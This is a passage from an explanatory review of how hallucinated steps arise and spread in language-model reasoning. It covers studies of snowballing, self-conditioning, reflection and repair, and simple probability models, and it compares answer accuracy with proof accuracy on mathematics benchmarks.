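In a separate experiment, the larger model was instructed to add irrelevant conditions to existing problems without changing the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the Instruct model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the Thinking model. On two harder sets, it fell by 6 to 8 points. This shows that irrelevant text in a question can distract a small model, but the hypothesis is about text the model wrote itself, which the experiment did not vary.

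Writing more text often helps a model recall facts in the ordinary sense. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored but cannot produce directly from facts it has not stored. When models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but only 5–15% of the others. So models do fail to state things they know, but in this setting a reasoning trace more often corrects that failure than causes it.

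Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning can help a model recall facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it first listed the kings in order. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its earlier reasoning, without the answer. It was right again, whereas meaningless filler of similar length did not help. Recalling the first nine kings apparently made the tenth easier to retrieve.

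If true facts in a trace help a model answer correctly, false ones might make a correct answer less likely. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces for each of 2,000 factual questions from two datasets and used a model with web search to check the facts in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one wrong fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

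Yu and colleagues cite this result on wrong recalled facts, and they are right to call it an association, because the researchers found the wrong facts in the traces rather than inserting them. A question about an obscure person, for example, is likely to produce both more wrong facts and more wrong answers, even if neither causes the other.

Gekhman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty by comparing traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with a wrong fact in the trace against its success rate without one. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would indicate no difference. This gap is smaller than the pooled one, so difficulty probably explains a good part of the pooled gap. Chance may explain some of what remains, because a success rate could be based on as few as ten traces,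 and random variation in the rates for clean traces flattens the line even when there is no real difference.

False facts and a wrong answer could also have a common cause within a single question. If a trace starts with a wrong guess about who the question means, it may misstate several facts and then reach the wrong answer. To show that a false fact causes the wrong answer, a researcher would have to take a sound trace, replace one true fact with a false one and let the model continue.

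### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A derivation can also fail when nothing in it is false. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test in which a program can check every step. A typical problem states that each cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true and show its reasoning. Most of the problems that mattered for the analysis replaced the real categories with invented ones such as "wumpus", so the model could not answer from memory.

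The program translated each sentence of the trace into formal logic and checked separately whether the step followed from what came before and whether it led towards the goal. From "Fae is a carnivore", the step "Fae is not herbivorous" passes both tests. "Fae is a mammal" is valid but does not help, and Saparov and He call such a step misleading. "Every carnivore is a cat" is invalid.

Of the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models tested, all OpenAI models from before ChatGPT, only the best version of InstructGPT did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of that model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. In the proofs that failed, the first departure from the correct route was usually a valid but misleading step. The model could handle single steps, but when several were available, it often chose the wrong one and did not return to the correct route.

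A proof can consist entirely of true statements and still never reach its goal. Such a proof contains no hallucinated step, yet it would score 0 for graph accuracy on STREET. Chen and colleagues would need to rule out such failures before attributing GPT-4's low scores to hallucination.

Counting hallucinated steps could also mislead. In one of Saparov and He's examples, a misleading step takes the model away from the goal, and the model later writes an invalid step. A grader looking for hallucinations would find the invalid step but miss the earlier misleading one.

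Saparov and He also used PrOntoQA to compare answer accuracy with several measures of proof accuracy across 48 experiments. The two agreed poorly when a proof had to consist of steps like those in the reference, and much better when any valid route to the conclusion counted. STREET's matching resembles the stricter measure, which supports the suspicion that the scoring caused part of GPT-4's gap between answers and derivations there. The lenient measure can still overstate derivation accuracy, because it accepts a proof with an invalid step as long as the proof also contains a valid route.

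The finding is a limited guide to hallucination in general. PrOntoQA uses one rule of inference and proofs of at most five steps, and it supplies all the premises. Algebra and arithmetic offer many more ways to draw a false conclusion, as the remainder problem and the sum of 304 show. Even if only 5.9% of steps are invalid, about a quarter of five-step proofs would contain at least one invalid step if the errors were independent.

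Reasoning models still fail on proofs that require looking far ahead, although their ability to search and backtrack should make wrong turns less harmful. Rameshkumar, Saparov and colleagues wrote path-finding problems as PrOntoQA-style sentences and asked models for the next step of a proof. They measured difficulty by how many steps ahead a model must look to tell which first step is right. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 stayed accurate on harder problems than ordinary models did, but their accuracy began to collapse somewhere between 10 and 64 steps and ended near the level of guessing. The researchers estimate that about half of the real proofs in one large collection are at least 16 lines long.

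In the DeepSeek-R1 traces from the path-finding version, the model overlooked or invented an edge, reasoned consistently from that mistake, and chose a bad route as a result. The traces suggest that a false statement about the prompt can misdirect a long search, so poor planning and hallucination need not be competing explanations for a reasoning model's failure.

### Proposed causes

Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models fail to separate the prompt from their own text. A model might mention a graph edge while exploring an idea and later rely on it as much as on one the user supplied. The researchers propose attaching a signal to each token that shows where it came from. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and an experiment by Rameshkumar and colleagues points to a simpler one. They gave models graphs that were single long chains, with no choices to make. Accuracy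 fell as the chains grew, but it was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the edges in the order of travel. This suggests that the models had trouble finding the right edge in a jumbled list, which can happen even when a model separates the prompt from its own text.

Another possible explanation is that models mix up similar labels. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest this because of the bias towards high-numbered vertices, which they think may reflect a weakness in how models represent numbers or order. The bias is well supported, since it appears in every model they could check, but similarity is a less convincing explanation. George and Heather are not similar names, and the favoured edge moved from 6–7 to 10–11 when the graphs grew. These pairs all come at the end of the order. The edges in the sample prompts are also sorted, so 6–7 comes last whenever it is present, and a model may have learned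 to predict it there. Shuffling the edges and giving the vertices random names would help to separate these possibilities.

Knowledge from training may also override the prompt. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats text generation as a search through a network of learned associations and describes two ways it can go wrong. In "path reuse", a memorised association overrides information in the context. In "path compression", the model replaces a chain of steps that appeared often in training with a single shortcut.

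PrOntoQA offers some support for both. InstructGPT did much better when the categories matched the real world, apparently because it could skip steps using what it already knew. It did slightly worse with false statements about real categories, such as "all mammals are cats", than with invented categories. Such shortcuts are harmless unless they disagree with the prompt, in which case they produce unsupported premises. However, path reuse is a poor explanation for the invented edges, because a model cannot have learned paths from a graph that researchers have just generated at random.

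Finally, a model may be under pressure to continue, because it has to generate something even when no good step is available. The PrOntoQA proof that went wrong and then became invalid fits this description, and the setup encouraged it, because each prompt contained eight worked examples that all ended in an answer. That is only one example, and there is better evidence for pressure that comes from training. Yu and colleagues find support across several studies for the idea that rewards favour answering over admitting uncertainty, though they still want an experiment that changes only the reward.

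They rate the evidence as limited or mixed for a related idea, that unchecked claims accumulate as traces grow. Longer traces give a model more chances to make mistakes but also more chances to correct them. In the colouring experiments, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made far fewer errors at higher reasoning effort. Heyman and Zylberberg also noticed many responses in which a model invented an edge and then corrected the mistake before answering, but they had no practical way to count them.

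## How one bad step affects later steps

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the extra mistakes and the extra corrections in a longer trace each matter.

Suppose a derivation has n steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. The probability that every step is right is then:

P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, P is about 37%. With p = 0.999, it is about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

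H = ln s / ln p

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about H = 69 steps without an error. If p = 0.999, H rises to about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would be hard to notice on a test of short questions, but it lets the model complete chains ten times as long at the same success rate.

Both formulas assume that the model never corrects itself. Suppose instead that it repairs a fraction c of its errors before any later step uses them. A step then does lasting damage only if it is wrong and stays wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − c), so:

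P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.8, the term in brackets is 0.998, and the chain of 100 steps succeeds 82% of the time. Repairing 80% of errors raises the success rate as much as making 80% fewer errors.

This version still assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. If the model spoils a fraction d of its correct steps when it rechecks them, each step ends up right with probability p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c. If d is 0.01, this probability falls to 0.9881 and the success rate to 30%, which is worse than with no checking. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 in this example, so even rare false alarms spoil more steps than checking repairs.

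### Why real steps are not independent

Models with the same average step accuracy of 99% can complete different shares of their chains without an error. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It completes 57% of 100-step chains without an error, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error, because its errors fall in fewer chains. If every 100-step chain instead contains one step that the model always gets wrong, and it gets the other steps right, its average is still 99% but it completes no chain without an error.

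Steps differ in difficulty. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b on 763 logic problems, all of which had a derivation to find. Errors became more common as the stated length of the proof increased. But among proofs of the same stated length, accuracy for gpt-oss-120b was 20 to 40 percentage points lower when the proof used a universal fact (a statement about everything of some kind). In almost every error, the model found no derivation rather than producing a wrong one. These failures look more like the missed edges in path-finding than a build-up of false steps, and pⁿ describes them poorly.

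An error in one step can make errors in later steps more likely, or it can prompt the model to stop and check. If a chain only counts as correct when it has no errors, the steps after the first error can't change the result. They matter when the error can be repaired, because a model that keeps building on it has more to undo.

### Snowballing

The best-known early evidence that one false statement leads to another comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

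| Question | Correct answer | False claim that would support the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? | Always yes | An invented factorisation |
| Did a US senator from this state attend this college? | Always no | A senator who did not fit both conditions |
| Do these 12 flights among 14 cities connect one given city to another? | Always no | A flight that is not on the list |

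The models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" in their first token and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%. When they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, without the rest of the explanation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers call a false claim a snowballed hallucination if the model makes it to stay consistent with an earlier error but can identify it as false in isolation.

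The recognition figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability to identify false claims. Every claim tested was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well even if it couldn't check facts about factors or senators. A similar bias could have affected the low accuracy figures, because all the questions in each set have the same correct answer. GPT-4 did far worse than random guessing, which suggests that it favoured one answer as well as being unable to work out the correct one in a single token.

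Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced their error rates, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. This fits the idea that committing to an answer too early caused many of the errors, but thinking step by step also gave the models room to do the calculation, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

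Hallucinations also snowballed within the reasoning steps. In one trace, ChatGPT listed three flights out of city E when there were only two, then chose the nonexistent one as its next step. In a separate session, it correctly said that this flight did not exist. When GPT-4 still answered a question wrongly with step-by-step prompting, its response contained a snowballed hallucination about 95% of the time. Choosing tokens more randomly did not help.

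*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the effect of earlier errors to learned associations. A false premise in the context, or a repeated wrong answer, strengthens the model's association with the wrong output, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" a more likely continuation. On this account, ordinary prediction of text from earlier text is enough to explain the effect, without a separate tendency to stay consistent.

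The flight and prime questions are hard to answer in one step because the model has to combine several intermediate results. *Faith and Fate* (2023) examined compositional tasks of this kind, such as multiplying long numbers, and argued that they expose a limit of transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. But a model can fail at a long multiplication simply because it has more operations to get wrong. To find out whether earlier errors cause new ones, a researcher has to vary the errors while keeping the task the same.

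### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The main experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply with only the total, without showing any working.

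All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but these models started with clearly higher accuracy, so their accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

The models' accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained their earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these possible causes by replacing the models' past replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

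Their measure of accuracy checks whether the model performs each new step correctly, given the total in the history. If the total should be 35 but the history gives 40, and the next number is 7, a reply of 47 counts as correct. The fall in accuracy therefore consists of new mistakes rather than wrong totals carried forward. A grader who compared each total with the true one would reject 47 as well, and so would count the carried-forward errors in addition to the new ones.

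Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of reasoning models. Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without writing out its working, whereas the reasoning model R1 passed 100, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 exceeded 2,100. Even a 50% success rate at 2,100 steps would imply no more than about one unrepaired error in 3,000 steps. That figure combines the two terms of the correction formula, because we cannot tell from a long successful run whether the model made few errors or repaired many.

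These results are from 2025, and newer models probably do better. The artificial errors were in replies from earlier turns, and the model wrote a new trace for the current turn, so the results don't show how errors within a trace affect its later steps. A model that ignores a wrong total from ten turns ago can still be misled by a false claim it has just written in its current trace.

### Reflection and repair

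Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, looked inside the traces. They asked reasoning models about internet protocols, whose published specifications allow a grader to check each claim. They then compared traces from 439 questions that consistently produced hallucinated answers with traces from 500 that produced correct ones:

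| Average per trace | Correct answer | Hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 |
| Wrong facts the model introduced itself | 0.73 | 6.73 |
| Wrong facts it went on to adopt | 0.53 | 3.06 |
| Wrong facts it corrected or rejected | 0.20 | 3.66 |
| Explicit reflections on earlier claims | 4.4 | 9.3 |

The failed traces contained about twice as many reflections and many more phrases such as "but wait". Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection often reinforces a wrong claim. In one of their cases, the model questions an earlier claim, becomes more confident in it without finding new support, and carries it through to the answer. Such cases show that a model can reread a claim without testing it. The averages are weaker evidence for this conclusion, because a model would make more errors and hesitate more on a topic it had learned poorly, even if the hesitation did no harm.

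In the same figures, the models corrected or rejected 54% of the wrong facts in the failed traces but only 26% in the successful ones. If failure came from a lack of repair, we would expect the reverse. The failed traces went wrong despite the higher rate of repair because they began with nine times as many errors. These shares are not estimates of c for ordinary use, because Lu and colleagues selected questions that gave consistent results over several attempts.

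Some traces relied on a wrong fact but still reached a correct answer. Among traces with correct answers, there was about one such error for every two traces. Zhang and colleagues also found that invalid chains could lead to correct answers under step-by-step prompting. In the graph-colouring study, models often invented an edge and then retracted it before answering.

The researchers also planted three errors in each of another 484 questions, and the models again gave hallucinated answers. In their traces, the models corrected or rejected 74% of the planted errors but introduced an average of 5.25 new ones. Sometimes a model identified a planted error and then invented other facts that supported the question's assumption. This resembles snowballing, except that the model stays consistent with the user's claim instead of its own.

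Counting errors in finished traces, as with Gekhman and colleagues' false facts, cannot show what any one error caused. Lu and colleagues instead edited traces and let the models continue. When they corrected a claim in a hallucinated trace, the model accepted the correction 71.8% of the time, but the hallucinated outcome was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Edits near the start had more influence than later ones.

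They describe this as resistance to correction. Part of it may have a simpler cause, the remainder problem, because a trace with nearly seven wrong facts still has several after an editor fixes one. In one of the printed cases, the model follows the edit and drops a false claim as a result, but other errors remain and the answer is still wrong.

The researchers also inserted errors into traces that had led to correct answers. In one example, the false claim affected part of the final answer. In another, the model dropped the false claim before finishing and gave nearly the same answer as before.

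### Persistence across a conversation

False claims can also outlast the reply that introduced them. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, tested this by turning 90 clinical cases into conversations, with eight versions of each case. One version gave all the information in order, and the others left out important evidence, added a contradictory statement, delayed the test results, or combined these changes. A judge model marked every claim unsupported by the information released so far, then tracked what happened to it.

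Missing and delayed evidence together did the most harm. The table shows how the rates changed on the 50 text-only cases:

| Model | Unsupported share of factual claims | Unsupported claims that persisted | Opportunities for reuse in which an unsupported claim contaminated later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% to 11% | 10% to 20% | 7% to 8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10% to 11% | 19% to 30% | 12% to 13% |
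| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% to 12% | 12% to 23% | 8% to 17% |

The models made only slightly more unsupported claims than before, but those claims were much more likely to stay in the conversation. A doctor who receives laboratory results late would expect them to replace earlier guesses, and the models were worse at doing this under these conditions. Even in the worst case, most unsupported claims still disappeared.

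Persistence alone does not show that an error was reused. The last column is a closer measure of reuse, and only Gemini got clearly worse on it. The pattern also has exceptions. On cases with images, GPT-5.5's share of unsupported claims rose from 5% to 12%, while persistence rose from 5% to 33%.

Adding an explicit contradiction to the missing and delayed evidence brought persistence on the text cases back down to 8–13%. A visible conflict apparently made the models recheck claims they would otherwise have kept. This suggests that the repair rate c depends on whether the context reveals the error, as well as on the model.

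All of these rates depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues compared the benchmark's automatic scores with human ratings on 440 answers and found only fair agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.32. That comparison covered general answer quality, not the persistence labels, so the accuracy of those labels is uncertain. The doubling for Claude comes from just 50 cases, though persistence rose for every model tested under this condition.

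### How reliable a single step is now

Current models can do difficult mathematics, but we can't assume from this that p is almost 1 for an easy step. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (November 2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four closely related ones. For one prompt, a model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

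The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% when one success over repeated attempts was enough. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and related prompts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

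A similar gap appears in programming. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, found that the pass rate over individual runs was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks a model could handle without retries. The gap was largest for systems in the middle of the range. This makes sense, because the results of a model that always succeeds or always fails don't vary between runs.

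If each step of a derivation were as unreliable as one of DeepMind's questions, even 98% accuracy would give a chain of 100 steps only a 13% chance of success. That estimate would be too pessimistic for most written reasoning, because Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions that at least one of five recent models had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. GPT-5's long runs of lookups and additions suggest an error rate many times lower. Together, these results show that a single value of p is of little use, because the same model may almost never fail at one kind of step but regularly fail at another that looks just as easy.

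The perfect scores with repeated attempts suggest that many failures are on problems the model can solve, so a second attempt has a fair chance of catching the error. But this works only if the model has some way to tell which of its two answers is right.

### When a derivation branches

So far, each step has depended on the one before, but many derivations branch. Suppose a model has to establish eight separate facts, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs until one conclusion is left. That takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps. If every step is necessary, the chance that all 15 are right is still p¹⁵, the same as for 15 steps in a single line.

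An error spreads further when the steps form a line than when they branch. In a line, a mistake at the first step puts all 14 later steps in doubt, and a mistake at a random step affects seven on average. In the branching version, a mistake in one of the eight initial facts affects only three later steps, and the average over all steps is about 2.3. The final conclusion is in doubt either way, but someone repairing the branching derivation has much less to redo. The four divisions in the remainder problem are separate branches, so a wrong remainder for 1024 does not make the other three wrong.

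If several branches rely on the same early result, an error in that result reaches all of them, so branching does not always limit the damage. An error on a branch that no later step uses, like step 8 of the digit puzzle, does not spread. The damage from reusing a bad step therefore depends on how many later steps rely on it, and its position in the text is only a rough guide.

However, a model writes its branches one after another, with the earlier ones in its input. Even when two branches are logically separate, a mistake in the first can make a mistake in the second more likely, which is how self-conditioning worked in the running-total task. A reasoning graph has no link for this influence, so it can show which conclusions inherit an error but not which new errors the model made because of it.

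## Why a right answer can survive bad steps and a derivation cannot

The formula pⁿ gives the chance that a derivation contains no bad step. The chance of a right answer is usually higher, because a model can make a mistake and still reach one.

Let q be the chance that every step is valid, in which case the answer is right too. Let g be the chance of a right answer when at least one step is bad. Then:

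answer accuracy = q + (1 − q)g

derivation accuracy = q

The gap between the two scores is (1 − q)g, so it is large when a model often makes mistakes and its answers often survive them. Rearranging gives g from a pair of published scores:

g = (answer accuracy − derivation accuracy) / (1 − derivation accuracy)

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and g is 0.6:

| Steps | Derivation accuracy | Answer accuracy |
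|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 75% |
| 300 | 5% | 62% |

Derivation accuracy approaches zero as the chain grows, while answer accuracy levels off at g. In practice g probably falls too, because longer chains tend to contain more mistakes.

Several things raise g, and the remainder problem, whose answer is 3, illustrates them. The answer may be easy to guess. A blind guess among the 33 possible remainders would rarely work, but it would work one time in five if the question offered five options. An error may also be in a step that nothing depends on. If the model wrote in its trace that 33 is prime, which is false, the multiplication would be unaffected. Errors can also cancel. The factors 1047 and 1050 leave remainders of 24 and 27, and a model that swapped the remainders would write two false steps and still get the right product. Finally, the model may recall the answer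 from training or recognise a familiar pattern, and then write steps that have little to do with how it got the answer.

A grader who reads every step would reject all of these solutions. The claim that hallucination does more harm in structured tasks could therefore mean two things. Models might make more bad steps when they have to produce a derivation. Or they might make just as many in both kinds of task, but a grader who reads the derivation catches mistakes that an answer check misses. In that case, stricter scoring alone could produce a large gap in scores.

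### Scoring the same solutions twice

The cleanest way to measure the gap is to score the same solutions twice, once on the final answer and once on the reasoning steps. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, using IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new inequality problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallists.

Proofs in ordinary prose are hard to check automatically, so every problem has a short answer. In a bound problem, the model must find the largest or smallest constant that keeps an inequality true. In a relation problem, it must choose the sign that belongs between two expressions, from six options.

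One relation problem in the training set compares (b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c with √a + √b + √c + 3 for positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. If all three numbers are 1, both sides equal 6. If they are 4, 1 and ¼, the left side is 14.875 and the right side is 6.5. These two trials rule out every option except "≥" and "none of the above", and "≥" is correct. A model that stopped there would have a good chance of the right answer but no proof, because two cases don't show that the relation holds in all the others.

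Five automatic judges, each built on a language model, read every solution. One checks the answer, and the other four each look for one kind of faulty step. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five, so overall accuracy is a measure of derivation accuracy. These are some of the results, with g worked out from them:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Derivation accuracy | g |
|---|---|---|---|
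| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 0.59 |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 0.36 |

For Grok 3 mini, for example, g is (0.715 − 0.060)/(1 − 0.060), or about 0.70. This means that about 70% of the solutions in which the judges found a flaw still had the right answer.

Lucky guesses cannot account for this, since giving the most frequent answer every time would score 18%. Grok 3 mini's g was also slightly higher on bound problems (0.72), which have no options to choose from, than on relation problems (0.68). More likely, the models try a few convenient values, which often reveals the right constant or sign without proving it. Sheng and colleagues also found that larger models gave more right answers without a similar rise in sound derivations.

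Not every flaw that the judges look for is a hallucinated step:

| Flaw | Average share of solutions with the flaw | What kind of failure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 85.0% | Mixed: some solutions leave out a step, and others assert something without support |
| General claim based on a few examples | 59.7% | Invalid inference |
| Improper approximation | 26.9% | Mostly a lack of rigour, but an invalid inference if the conclusion depends on the lost digits |
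| Miscalculation | 6.8% | Invalid inference |

The most common flaw is also the hardest to classify. Skipping two lines of routine algebra is an omission, but stating where the minimum lies without giving a reason is a hallucinated step under the broad definition, even if the statement is true. The published rates don't separate the two. Plainly false arithmetic was rare, and only one of o1's 200 solutions failed the check for it. Most people would describe o1's proofs as incomplete rather than hallucinated, so the fall from 62.5% to 8.0% overstates the damage from hallucination in the everyday sense.

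The judges may also reject some sound proofs, which would make g look too high. But if o1's true derivation accuracy were 30% instead of 8%, its g would still be 0.46. The main test's 10,000-token limit on reasoning models caused a more serious distortion for a few other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably seldom finished, and it scored 7.0% on answers and 6.0% overall, which gives a g of about 0.01. In a smaller test on 40 of the problems, its overall accuracy was 43%.

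For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), thirteen human judges marked 5,062 proofs from six models as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, and their instructions allowed minor omissions in a proof. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

One part of the corpus uses 112 short-answer problems from MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics contests. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges then graded the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by only about 8% for Gemini and by almost 30% for o3. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

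Answer accuracy alone could not have revealed this difference. A model with q = 0.8 and g = 0.5 would score 90%, and so would one with q = 0.6 and g = 0.75. The first model's derivations would be much more useful to someone who needed a proof.

The size of the gap also depends on the problems and the grading. On IneqMath, 57% of o3's right answers passed every step check, compared with 24% for o4-mini. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 did clearly worse than o4-mini. The token limit may explain part of the reversal, since it probably removed many of o3's longer solutions from the IneqMath figures.

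Both studies keep the solutions fixed and change only the scoring. They are good evidence that answer checks miss many bad steps, and better evidence of this than GPT-4's graph scores on STREET, where a sound derivation could fail because it didn't match the reference. But they cannot show that asking for a proof makes a model produce more bad steps.

### Proof contests since 2025

Other benchmarks test answers and proofs on separate problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presented IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind used while developing its olympiad system. The answer set has 400 past contest problems, altered to make memorised solutions less useful. The proof sets have 30 basic and 30 advanced problems, and human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7 points.

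| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

We can't calculate g from these figures, because the answers and proofs belong to different problems. The proof scores also include partial credit, so 20% is not the share of faultless proofs. Still, difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole difference between GPT-5's 65.6% on answers and 20.0% on proofs. About 60% of the answer problems are rated medium or hard by IMO standards, and about two thirds normally would be in the advanced proof set, which consists of five complete six-problem contests. A likelier reason, which Luong and colleagues also give, is that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving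 it.

Recall can also raise proof scores. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, scored 76.2% on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which were already public, but only 11.1% on 18 newly written problems. Technical failures caused three of its zeros on the new problems, too few to explain the difference.

Proof scores have since risen quickly. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that the best model averaged less than 25% on the 2025 USAMO, with flawed logic and unjustified assumptions among the main faults. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the MathArena team, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. A panel of language models graded those proofs, and the team then reviewed every solution by hand.

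Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in July 2026 the model earned all 42 points on that year's IMO without tools. The cutoff for a gold medal was 29. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three models accepted all 24. Human experts graded one solution per problem and gave each full marks. Even if the 24 solutions were independent, a perfect record would be compatible with a true success rate of about 88%, so it doesn't prove that bad steps have disappeared.

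Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, lists a score of 91.9% on the advanced proof set of IMO-Bench in March 2026 for Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research. It lists 35.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, so not every leading model could routinely write good proofs yet that spring.

For the best models, the gap on olympiad problems has now almost closed. If q is 0.98, the gap (1 − q)g cannot be more than 0.02, however easy the answers are to guess. But a model that seldom makes mistakes could still reach the right answer most of the times it makes one, so a small gap doesn't mean that g has fallen.

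First Proof tests AI systems on harder, previously unseen mathematical problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026. Scientific American put its score at six or seven and described proofs with many missing citations. A missing citation makes a proof harder to check, but the uncited result may well be true. Stronger models have appeared since then, so these scores don't mark a limit on what AI systems can do.

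### Do steps have to be valid to help?

If models often reach right answers despite bad steps, the validity of the steps may matter less than their presence. Early experiments tested this by changing the worked examples in a prompt. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) describes one in which researchers rewrote the reasoning in every example by hand to make it invalid. The invalid examples still gave most of the benefit of valid ones. Whether the steps were relevant to the question and in a coherent order mattered more than whether they were valid.

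Critics replied that the tasks were too few and too easy, so *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the hardest tasks from a large benchmark. It again found similar gains from valid and invalid reasoning, as well as logical errors in some of the prompts earlier researchers had used.

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that, when given invalid examples, ChatGPT still solved 79.2% of the GSM8K word problems and GPT-4 solved 89.5%, nearly the same as with valid ones. The examples apparently showed the models what an answer should look like, while the ability to do the arithmetic came from training.

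This explanation also limits what the experiments can show. The invalid steps were in the prompt, and the model could still reason correctly about the new question. A false step in the model's own reasoning about that question could do far more harm, because later steps may depend on it.

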